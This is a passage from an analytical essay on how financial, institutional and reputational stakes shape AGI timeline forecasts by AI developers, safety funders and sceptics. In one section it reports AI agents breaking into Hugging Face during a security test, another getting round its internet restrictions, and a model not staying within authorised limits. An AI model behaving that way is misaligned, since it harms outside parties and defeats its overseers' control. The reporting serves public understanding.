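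In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI. The dialogue fits both accounts, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear tests in 1963 while both were building missiles. A better test would be Proctor and Inlow's method, which was to work out what a large missile programme would need and then look for it. A Chinese state race to AGI would probably need the government to concentrate scarce chips in one or two laboratories, pay for training runs too large for private companies, and stop its best laboratories from publishing their models. Most of these steps would be hard to hide for long, and a Chinese company that publishes its best model gives rivals something a government in such a race would want to keep.

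## Which way do AI developers' interests push their forecasts?

AI developers have reasons to name early dates for advanced AI, and other reasons to name late dates or none. Which reasons are stronger depends on the audience. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had to address several audiences at once. It was selling shares to the public for the first time, so it had to publish a prospectus describing its business and its risks, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking the whole industry to slow down.

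### What an early date brings them

Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in 2025 and at $965 billion in May 2026, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). In November it sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If all of that value came from one future product, and investors wanted a return of 25 per cent a year, each year of delay would cut the company's value by a fifth, or about $300 billion.

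The real loss would be smaller, because Anthropic already had sales of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but people disagree about how much smaller. The technology writer Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, argues that the share sale makes sense only to someone who believes Anthropic is about to win a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the company already profitable, excluding a large accounting charge that mostly reflects its own rising value. If thezvi is right, people could buy the shares for the existing business, and a date for AGI would add much less to the price. The results so far don't settle the question, since Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

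Anthropic has also committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. It owes $69.8 billion of this within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that slower growth than expected could leave the company short of cash, because customers pay for what they use while many of the computing costs are fixed. Signing such contracts would have been reckless for managers who privately expected slow progress, so the contracts are some evidence that Anthropic's managers believe their own forecasts. But having signed, they also have a reason to overlook signs of a slowdown.

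OpenAI depends even more on future investors. It reportedly expects to spend nearly $280 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. Like Corrin's founder, chief executive Sam Altman has to persuade investors again each time the company needs money.

Developers also compete for a small number of researchers and pay them partly in shares. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive said he was exaggerating. A researcher choosing between two developers will probably prefer the one that seems more likely to build the important systems first.

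Governments can help AI developers with permits, tax breaks and loans. Developers can more easily ask for this help if they expect the technology in three years rather than thirty. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres, at the White House in January 2025. That October OpenAI asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. In November its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for its borrowing, then withdrew the remark.

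Customers may buy early because they are afraid of falling behind. In IBM's 2025 survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64 per cent said this fear led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood their value. IBM sells AI services, so it benefits from publishing the figure, but executives have little reason to invent such an unflattering answer.

### Reasons to say later, or nothing

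An executive who says that a dangerous system is a year away invites the government to step in. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious accident with any company's AI could bring "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists possible nationalisation among the political risks. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, because the company would not allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute wasn't about when powerful AI would arrive, but an executive who says his product will soon be militarily decisive gives officials a stronger reason to want control of it.

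Developers' candour about risk can also help people who sue them. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy groups has accused Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, and a lawyer could quote that estimate as evidence that he knew of the danger. Anthropic tells investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

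Voters may blame an executive who predicts mass unemployment. The benefits and costs of AI were a central issue in the American midterm elections of November 2026, according to The Irish Times. Amodei risked that blame in May 2025, when he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years.

Rivals hear these forecasts too, so if a company has found a method that works, giving an accurate early date may tip them off. Anthropic is concerned enough about losing secrets to warn that people might get jobs there under false identities to steal them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

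Securities law discourages a company from speaking while it is selling shares. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to answer a columnist's questions about its prospectus, citing "quiet period" rules that restrict what a company may say during a share sale. American law's safe harbour for forecasts doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares, so a predicted date that proved too early could expose Anthropic to more liability in a prospectus than in an interview.

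Finally, missing a predicted date is embarrassing and can lower the share price. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. In August, after the new GPT-5 disappointed many users, he said AGI was not a very useful term. Anthropic's founders write that several partners advised them never to let the company be worth a dollar more than it really was, advice that would rule out naming a date they expect to miss.

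The most convenient date for a developer may therefore be a few years away, soon enough to attract investors but far enough off that regulators can wait. Joly found, however, that promoters of genetic modification talked about different things to different audiences. An AI developer can do the same, promising cures soon while giving no dates for dangers. Amodei's forecasts don't fit that pattern, because some of his earliest dates are for dangers.

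### The contract that put a price on AGI

For several years, OpenAI stood to gain money from reaching AGI early, while its largest investor, Microsoft, stood to lose money. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Under the two companies' contract, Microsoft's licence covered only the technology OpenAI built before its board decided that it had reached AGI. OpenAI also paid Microsoft a share of its revenue, which press reports put at 20 per cent.

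This gave OpenAI a reason to choose an easy definition of AGI and Microsoft a reason to insist on a hard one. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed a year earlier to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits for its early investors.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in February 2025 that a company declaring its own AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He preferred to wait for world economic growth of 10 per cent a year. He may have been right, but he also had a lot to lose from an early declaration. In June, Wired reported that OpenAI had written an unpublished paper dividing AI progress into levels, and that a precise scale might have made it harder for the company to declare AGI. OpenAI denied holding the paper back to protect its position with Microsoft.

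OpenAI and Microsoft revised their contract in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including those built after AGI, but its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. If OpenAI had sales of $40 billion a year and paid Microsoft a fifth of that, confirmation a year earlier could save it up to $8 billion, though the companies also agreed to spread the payments over a longer period.

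Altman could predict AGI for 2027 without ending Microsoft's licence, because a forecast is not a declaration that AGI has been reached. The forecast could still help him bargain. The sooner Microsoft expected AGI, the less its old licence was worth and the more it should have been willing to concede to change the terms. Microsoft did win rights that extend beyond AGI in the new contract. Nobody outside the negotiations can say whether Altman's public confidence affected the deal, and his August remark about the term AGI would have been strange if he were only bargaining.

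### Do they say the same thing in private?

If developers exaggerate, we would expect them to give later dates to their colleagues than to their investors. The closest we have to a test is the material that courts, journalists and securities law have forced developers to make public, and there is little of it.

Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI as a non-profit, left in 2018, and later sued it for abandoning its original purpose. The lawsuit, Musk v. OpenAI, made some private papers public, including an email Sam Altman sent Musk in May 2015. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. Three months earlier, he had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. So he was taking the prospect seriously, in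 private and in public, before he had OpenAI to promote.

Other documents show that money mattered. In private notes from 2017, Greg Brockman, another founder, asked himself what would get him to $1 billion. The notes are evidence of a motive, but they don't show whether he shortened a forecast. The best-known documents concern who would control OpenAI and how to pay for it. Testimony about what people expected at the time is even weaker evidence, since witnesses gave it years later with a great deal of money at stake.

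Altman has published some of OpenAI's internal targets. In October 2025 he wrote that the company aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added, "We may totally fail at this goal." A target isn't a forecast, because managers often set targets they expect to miss, but he did at least tell the public about the risk of failure. OpenAI could sincerely expect an automated researcher in 2028 and still expect AGI, by the financial definition, years later. It reportedly expects to use up nearly $280 billion by 2030, so it would have trouble passing a test based on $100 billion of profit before then. But companies pay for data centres before they earn anything from them, and an automated researcher might not be very profitable at first.

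A share prospectus is useful here because its authors can be sued for false statements. OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft in June 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*), and Altman has suggested that the company will probably not go public before 2027. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October.

In September Amodei had warned that an AI might be able to direct enough agents to seize control of the whole internet in as little as six to twelve months, as Boston 25 News reported. The passages that reporters have quoted from the prospectus describe similar dangers but give no date. Anthropic writes that it might not notice a sharp speed-up in its own progress "until after it has occurred" (quoted in Carpenter, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO statement*). It also says that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that some of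 its staff worry about this. This wording is much less alarming than Amodei's figure of 10 to 25 per cent.

Anthropic devoted 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages to risks, while SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250 when it sold shares that June. But thezvi, who compares the prospectus with what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere, finds that it mentions existential risk only briefly and makes the company look as normal as possible. Lawyers' habits could explain both the many pages on risk and the muted content, because lawyers add warnings freely to protect the company and leave out dates and probabilities that somebody might later prove wrong. The difference between Amodei's interviews and the prospectus is therefore weak evidence that he exaggerates in interviews.

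Statements about the present are easier to compare than forecasts. In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that its AI model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted (Fortune, 2026). In its prospectus, Anthropic says that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research. It also tells investors that its growth may slow, since recent sales may reflect early adopters, according to NDTV's *IPO-Bound Anthropic Warns Of 'Existential Risks To Humanity'*. The company was therefore willing to repeat, in vaguer words, the main factual basis for its early forecast dates in a document where a false statement could be expensive.

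Anthropic's policy proposals are in more tension with its business interests. Favaro and Clark warned that AI might soon design and train its own successors with little human involvement, and the company called for an industry-wide pause. According to thezvi, the prospectus makes this process, recursive self-improvement, the core of the business plan, and Anthropic says it will lose to rivals without it. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up. Anthropic may sincerely fear this race, but its investors are funding the development it warns about.

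### A promise that nobody can check

Some scholars think the vagueness of what is promised matters more than the date. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that ordinary hype is short-lived because people soon see whether the product works, while "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time. He examines statements by AI leaders and finds uncertainty about what AGI is, what it would be for, when it will come, what it would be worth, and how it would affect politics, the economy and human survival. Each uncertainty lets a company replace a failed story with a new one. It can say that the definition of AGI was wrong or that the next model will achieve it, whereas a company that promises a better insulin can't easily recover if the insulin doesn't work.

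Such promises suit venture capital funds, which depend on rare, enormous successes. Belsunces Gonçalves also argues that leaders use the promise to present regulation as obsolete. The paper is a theoretical study of what people say, so it can't show how much of the investment was attracted by vague promises rather than by products that customers pay for.

Single terms can be vague too. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) describe terms that have a narrow technical meaning and a richer everyday one. Researchers who introduced "chain-of-thought" prompting, which makes a model write intermediate steps before its answer, said it was an open question whether the model was really reasoning, but their title stated that the method "elicits reasoning". LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting", which means benefiting from the everyday meaning and retreating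 to the technical one when somebody objects. They say it doesn't require any intent to deceive, because the words spread through a system that rewards them.

Like "agent" and "hallucination", "AGI" can mean one thing to the public and another to AI developers. The public took it to mean a machine as capable as a person, while OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly defined it by profit in their contract. An executive who said that AGI was close could have meant either.

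The weakness of this account is that AI has improved quickly on tests whose results anyone can check. The research organisation METR estimates how long a software task can be, measured by the time it takes a skilled person, for a model to succeed at it half the time. "Time Horizon 1.1" (METR, January 2026) puts this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction cut the values for recent models by up to a fifth, which leaves most of the increase intact. The tasks are well defined and have clear answers, so the results don't establish when AGI will come, but people who expected steady progress from 2023 had better grounds than a vague promise.

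AI was just as vague a promise in the 1970s and 1980s, and its funding was still cut. Vagueness may help developers survive a missed date, but it can't by itself explain why customers spent more than $33 billion with Anthropic in nine months. Belsunces Gonçalves is more persuasive about the last step of the argument, from models that write code to a machine that can do nearly anything, because neither METR's tests nor the sales figures measure that step.

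### Pausing, and asking rivals to pause

In the summer of 2026, AI developers gave up some money because of their early dates and warnings, which wouldn't be expected if these were only salesmanship. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a July security test, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in August. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got round its internet restrictions, and OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. Reuters reported at the end of the month that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

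These pauses are good evidence that the companies took the faults in their models seriously, but weaker evidence that they sacrificed much. OpenAI's August pause stopped training but not sales, which were running above $40 billion a year, or about $1.5 billion every two weeks. Releasing an agent that might attack strangers' computers could also have cost far more in lawsuits and lost customers. By late October thezvi was already waiting for version 6.2 of Astra, so the shelved release may not have delayed OpenAI for long. A company could also pause because its current models are hard to control while privately expecting AGI to be twenty years away.

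Amodei went further in his essay of 12 September, arguing that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Altman and Musk also called for a slowdown. On one reading, they mean it, because they can see unreleased models, had just watched agents escape control, and fear that stopping alone would hand the lead to somebody less careful. This reading would explain why Anthropic, according to thezvi, will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the industry does. It also fits Altman's warnings from 2015.

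On the other reading, the call for a slowdown is competitive strategy. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue, and a rule that held every company in its place would protect that lead. Costly safety checks would also be harder for a small newcomer to afford, and a company that helps write the rules can favour its own methods. An offer to slow down if everybody else does also commits a company to nothing until they accept. But a slowdown could hurt the leader if it let rivals catch up, as a limit on how capable models may become probably would. Warnings of danger may also work as advertising, since they imply a powerful product.

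The two readings predict much the same speeches and the same early dates, so speeches can't show which one is right. A slowdown would also make the dates harder to check, because a forecaster whose prediction didn't come true on time could attribute the miss to the slowdown.

A company's actions are better evidence of its sincerity when they cost it money. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and said the company would not bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Its founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so outside shareholders can't easily force them to break that promise. The pressure from its computing bills is harder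 to resist. If Anthropic holds back a finished model for months while a rival sells a similar one, and pays most of the $69.8 billion anyway, it will look much more likely that the company is sincere.

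## Which way do the interests of safety advocates and sceptics push theirs?

Most safety advocates don't sell AI, so a near date doesn't raise the price of anything they own. They do need donations, readers and jobs, which are easier to get when the danger looks close. But a date can be too near to help them. Suppose a charity is raising money for a five-year research programme. If its director says that AI will escape human control in two years, donors may ask what the programme is for. If she says fifty years, they will give to something more pressing. The best date for raising money is perhaps ten years away, whatever she believes.

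### The "AI timelines scam"

In July 2019 Jessica Taylor published an essay called "The AI Timelines Scam". She had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about advanced AI, and she thought the technical arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive soon were weak. She attributed the popularity of early dates to pressures on the people who named them. She argued that early dates raise money, and that fear of falling behind a rival, like the fear of Japan in the 1980s, justifies secrecy, which stops outsiders from checking the reasoning. She also argued that critics get shamed. When the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out the limits of deep learning, the method behind modern neural networks, AI researchers rebuked him on Twitter for saying what everybody already knew. Taylor thought that if everybody already knew about these limits,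 they had a good reason to expect AGI to arrive late.

Her evidence about Marcus was mixed. One researcher she had quoted replied that she had taken him slightly out of context. He said that he was more sceptical about AI than Marcus, and that Marcus tended to speak optimistically about AGI in the fairly near term. Another reader thought researchers were annoyed because Marcus seemed to claim he had said it first.

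The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected to the word "scam" because he thought it equated dishonesty with "honest reporting of unconsciously biased reasoning", which nearly everybody is guilty of. Taylor answered that she didn't know how conscious the fraudster Bernie Madoff was of lying, but that he ran a pyramid scheme either way. She has a point about the damage, but Alexander's distinction still matters for choosing a remedy.

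Alexander's better objection was that someone could have written an equally convincing essay about bias towards late dates. If so, Taylor's examples shouldn't change anyone's mind, because she could have found them even if the overall bias wasn't towards early dates. He suggested asking AI researchers which opinions they would feel uncomfortable stating. Taylor replied that she couldn't have written the opposite essay without lying, and that courts let each side make its case separately.

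Other readers then made much of the opposite case. One argued that most AI researchers favoured late dates for AGI because they remembered the AI winters and feared for their credibility and funding if the hype collapsed. This reader cited statements by the famous researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Rodney Brooks that AGI was far away. These statements show what respectable opinion was, but the four may simply have believed it.

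Secrecy can also skew publicly stated forecasts towards later dates. A researcher who expects AGI soon because she has noticed that two existing methods would work well together may keep quiet in case somebody combines them, while a colleague who sees an obstacle can publish it safely. Taylor wrote that she would have published a very different essay, "or none at all", if she had believed the arguments for an early date. Somebody later recalled a confidential talk in 2018 at which two people insisted on keeping their early dates private because they feared that publicity would persuade others that AI was important without persuading them that it was dangerous. As a compromise, one reader of Taylor's essay proposed publishing the dates and saying what share of the reasoning had to stay private.

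Alexander also pointed out that most of the people he knew who expected AGI soon worked for non-profits, which don't sell AI. Another reader thought non-profits and universities had even more reason than companies to call a technology dangerous, because they sell advice, which is in more demand when a new technology seems to bring great opportunities and great risks.

In 2025 one participant returned to the discussion and admitted having been "way too bearish" about the practical effects of AI. They said the boosters had been "straightforwardly directionally correct" that people underrated AI. This is a fair correction, and it shows that a forecast can have the right direction even if its maker gains from it. It doesn't show that the boosters' dates were right. Taylor had cited a survey in which 73 per cent of technology executives expected the "singularity", a runaway acceleration of technology,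 within ten years, and that period has not ended.

### Did a large funder favour late dates?

MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, made the opposite charge in December 2025. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was for years one of the largest funders of AI safety work. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) accused it of promoting forecasts that put transformative AI too late and its risks too low, and of funding people accordingly. His main examples were a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, whose middle estimate for transformative AI was about 2050, and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5 per cent. He thought the foundation's staff were earnest but had failed to protect their beliefs from "what plays well with our funders and friends". He invited people who had worked there to prove him wrong.

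Some of them agreed with part of it. One researcher who knew the foundation well accepted that its position around 2020 was roughly thirty years and a 10 per cent chance of ruin. Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw its AI work from 2016 to 2022, estimated in 2021 that transformative AI had at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036 and a 50 per cent chance by 2060. He now puts the chance at more than 50 per cent by about 2031. By his current judgement, his earlier dates were probably too late.

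The defenders denied that these dates determined the funding. They said most of the safety grants were meant for scenarios in which AI came sooner and was more dangerous than the reports suggested. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI arrives within fifteen years, and a grant does ten times as much good if it does, because little other work will have been done by then. The early scenario then accounts for 0.2 × 10 = 2 units of expected benefit, and the late one for 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. A funder who thinks AI will probably come late should therefore still give the early scenario about 70 per cent of the weight. Outsiders can easily mistake such a plan for a forecast, and some of the urgency that Taylor saw in 2019 may have reflected planning of this kind.

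Yudkowsky criticised funders for conceding only a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036. He compared them to an expensively dressed expert on a sinking ship who announces a 10 per cent chance of serious flooding by next week while somebody else is trying to fill the lifeboats. The comparison assumes that the ship is visibly sinking, but as the blogger titotal replied, neither AGI nor ruin has happened, so nobody can yet say that the foundation's estimates were bad. Matthew Barnett added that Cotra's report had set an extreme standard for transformative AI, a roughly tenfold speed-up in world economic growth, and that 2050 was still a reasonable estimate for that.

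Yudkowsky had also blamed "Oxford" effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. Toby Ord, one of the best known of them, replied with forecasts he had collected in 2017, when he asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probabilities for AGI over time without seeing one another's. The eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. Five of the eight were 2034 or earlier, so the charge doesn't fit most of these people. These records are better evidence than people's memories of their past views, although Ord chose which ones to report.

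Yudkowsky suggested that a funder's opinion could change researchers' forecasts through a mixture of selection and researchers "knowing implicitly where their bread is buttered". According to the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a former grantee once asked somebody at the foundation what they believed about a question. The person refused to say because they didn't want grantees to copy their views, though grantees could still read the published reports.

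The forecasts themselves are a better test. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which later received large grants from Open Philanthropy, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in such tournaments) expected the most expensive AI training run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Cotra's 2020 report had predicted billion-dollar runs by 2025. If the superforecasters had been trying to please Open Philanthropy, they should have named far higher figures. Yudkowsky answered that Open Philanthropy might have let them know that it wanted disagreement, but only towards later dates. That is possible, but if agreeing and disagreeing with a funder both count as deference, no forecast could count against his theory.

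His most specific evidence was a 2023 contest in which Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays that might change its mind about AI dates and risks. He claimed that all the money went to arguments for later dates and lower risk, which is nearly right. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports that 135 people or teams entered and six won a total of $225,000. Five of the six winning titles point towards late dates or low risk, among them "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default". The sixth, on what comparable events suggest about the chance of an AI catastrophe, doesn't show which way the essay argues. The foundation gave another $75,000 to the organisers of the superforecasters' tournament, which it called the best recent challenge to its views.

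If the entries had been split evenly and the judges had no preference, the chance of all five winners leaning the way Yudkowsky predicted would be one in 32. If four in five entries argued for later dates or lower risk, it would be about one in three. Nobody seems to have published the split, but a contest that invites challenges to an unusually worried funder will probably attract people who are less worried. Schukraft explained that the judges all came from Open Philanthropy because the aim was to change its own thinking, and an outsider would find it harder to represent its point of view. He also wrote that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. The prizes are therefore only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's charge.

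Everybody in this argument had a stake. The defenders were mostly judging their own work or their friends', and Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, had wanted larger grants than it got. One commenter said that the foundation had once considered giving MIRI between $500,000 and $1.5 million, and chose the lowest sum partly for the signal it would send. If that is accurate, it suggests that the foundation cared about looking respectable, but it doesn't show that the foundation's forecast dates were late for that reason.

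### Hiring people who agree

An organisation can also bias its forecasts by choosing whom to employ. In April 2025 three researchers left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. Some people who had supported Epoch because they feared AI were angry that its former staff would now speed up AI development.

One participant in the argument that followed thought Epoch could either hire people with varied opinions and accept that some would leave to start AI companies, or hire only people who believed that AGI was near and dangerous, which would make its forecasts lean that way too. Others suggested compromises, such as hiring people of any opinion who agreed not to work on speeding up AI. The reply was that such contracts would be onerous and probably illegal, and that a social norm strong enough to work would put off the people whose disagreement Epoch needed.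 Hiring by opinion would move a team's average forecast without anyone changing their own, just as the public hears 2025 if investors fund only Corrin.

Forecasters' dates for AGI don't always match their interests. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away, although an early date would presumably help his company raise money. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts him with Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the "AI 2027" scenario and whose median forecast was around 2031. The two disagree about how much AI's test scores reveal about progress towards human-level machines. An organisation that hired only people who expect AGI early would miss this disagreement, which is one of the most useful in the field.

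### Does a warning of doom advertise the product?

Some sceptics think the warnings help the companies they are aimed at. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about what its product can do but judges the product bad rather than good. For example, a critic who says that social media can control people's minds repeats a claim that helps the company sell advertising. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar argument about AI in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They see predictions of doom and paradise as two versions of the same hype, which distracts people from the harm AI already does to workers and to people whom automated systems misjudge.

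Whether a warning about AI works as advertising depends on whom it would persuade. An investor who hopes for a hundredfold return might be drawn to a company whose product could overpower mankind, and so might an engineer who wants to work on the most important technology in the world. A hospital choosing software to write up patients' notes would presumably be put off, and so would an insurer or a regulator. The effect on the company is therefore mixed. When an advocate outside the company gives the warning, any advertising value goes to somebody else, so criti-hype can describe the effect of her warning but doesn't explain why she gives it.

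Vinsel's complaint is also about accuracy, since a critic who relies on a company's press releases will repeat its exaggerations. That was a serious objection to much writing about AI in 2021, but it is weaker against critics who rely on independent tests or on what AI agents did to Hugging Face.

Some people have risked or given up money to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He believed refusing would cost him shares he had already earned, which The New York Times valued at about $1.7 million, most of his net worth. After the agreements became public, OpenAI said it would not take such shares back, but Kokotajlo couldn't have counted on that when he refused. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested, warning that AI could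 kill everybody, according to NDTV. Anthropic went public two months later, so he may have given up a great deal of money.

It's hard to call these warnings advertisements for companies the men had just left. They may have felt they were giving up less than the share price suggests, if they thought money could soon be worthless. But that makes the sacrifice better evidence that they meant what they said, because it would seem small only to someone who held that belief. Leaving also brought them attention, and Kokotajlo now runs an organisation that publishes AI forecasts, which gives him a stake in early dates that he didn't have in 2024.

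Sincere people can still be wrong, and the public hears from an unusual group. A researcher who resigns in alarm makes the news, while the thousands who read the same internal reports and stay do not. Some stay because they aren't worried and others because they want to keep their salaries, so counting resignations doesn't help much unless we know what the rest think.

### What sceptics gain

Sceptics have audiences too. Bender and Hanna sell a book, and Marcus writes a newsletter and has written books about what AI can't do. Their readers include people who are tired of hype or afraid for their jobs, and would be disappointed to hear that the latest model is very good. A sceptic who changes her mind may lose these readers, much as a safety advocate who moves her forecast to a later date may lose donors.

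Some sceptics also sell an alternative. LeCun, who doubts that today's kind of chatbot can reach human-level intelligence, left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds AI in a different way. He gains if investors believe the popular method will fail and his will work, so he has an incentive to predict late dates for his rivals and an earlier one for himself. But he held the same opinion for years before he had a company to promote, which is a reason to think he believes it.

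Academics who forecast a late date for AGI have been rewarded with respectability. One AI safety researcher later recalled social pressure from academic colleagues against giving even a 20 per cent chance that scaling up existing methods would lead to AGI. Academics also lose little if a late date comes to look wrong. Hinton said in 2023 that he had once thought human-level AI was thirty to fifty years away or more, and that he no longer did. The following year he won the Nobel Prize in Physics. His change of mind probably did more for his public standing than an early forecast would have in 2018.

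Predicting no change is also safe because it is right in most years. Suppose AGI arrives twenty years from now. A sceptic who says every January that it won't arrive that year will be right nineteen times out of twenty, and wrong only about the year that mattered. An advocate who says every January that it will arrive that year will be wrong nineteen times. The sceptic's record looks far better, though neither of them knew anything about when AGI would come. It would be fairer to compare the same kind of forecast from both, such as a probability for each year or a score on a particular test by a particular date.

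Most sceptics have lost little by making their forecasts, and so have most safety advocates. Hanna gave up a job at Google in 2022, though her public complaints were about the company's culture, not its forecasts. Sceptics who take research money from AI companies may have more to lose by speaking up, and we are less likely to hear from them.

### What the title "AI 2027" may cost

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues published "AI 2027", a detailed story in which AI companies automate their own research and lose control of the AI it produces. Alexander, who had answered Taylor in 2019, helped to write it. In a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky complained that the title "AI 2027" sacrificed credibility in 2027 for "some short-term gains at the expense of more cooperative actors". If nothing like the story happens in 2027, people will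 laugh at everybody who warns about AI, including those who named no year.

Kokotajlo replied that his team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had objected to it before publication. The team had taken a survey to choose the name. Kokotajlo's favourites were "What 2027 Looks Like", "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like", and in hindsight he thought only the last would have been better. A colleague pointed out that the scenario was never a confident prediction, as its website said. The team considered 2027 roughly the single most likely year for AGI, which is compatible with expecting it later, as Lifland did.

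How much trust forecasters lose when an event doesn't happen depends on what their audience thinks they predicted. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a group of forecasters is reliable. If they are, the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is 30 per cent, and if they aren't, it is 2 per cent. If 2027 ends without AGI, her trust in them should fall from 50 per cent to about 42 per cent, since even reliable forecasters would have expected that outcome seven times in ten. But if she read only the title of their forecast and took it to mean a 90 per cent chance, her trust should fall to about 9 per cent, even though the forecast and the evidence are the same.

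Others defended the title. One commenter thought that it was meant to win attention and that no alternative would have won as much. Another said that people who expect AGI soon should say so loudly, partly so that everyone can see when they are wrong. A third, who thought the forecast's dates too early, doubted that the title mattered much. This commenter argued that nobody will mind a slightly wrong year if AI is plainly changing the world in 2027, and that calling it "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped if it isn't.

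Yudkowsky had named years himself. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everybody by 1 January 2030, and in December 2022 he wrote that children conceived then "may have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which they would start in about 2028. He had called the bet not very serious, and he says he has long told people to stop trading dates. But readers remember the dates, and if they pass, an advocate who only half meant them loses as much credibility as one who was sure.

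When a predicted date passes without the event, everyone who gave the same warning loses credibility, but the attention for the prediction goes mostly to whoever named the year. Each advocate therefore has a reason to be bolder than is good for advocates as a group, like the AI research groups of the 1980s that could not risk writing modest proposals. A failed promise wastes money, whereas a warning could still come true after people have stopped believing it.

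## Do people with a stake in AI forecast earlier dates than people without one?

Company leaders, safety advocates and sceptics can all gain from the dates they forecast. If those gains affect their forecasts, groups with different stakes should give different dates on average. Researchers first compared such groups when the main stake was a career in AGI research rather than shares in a company.

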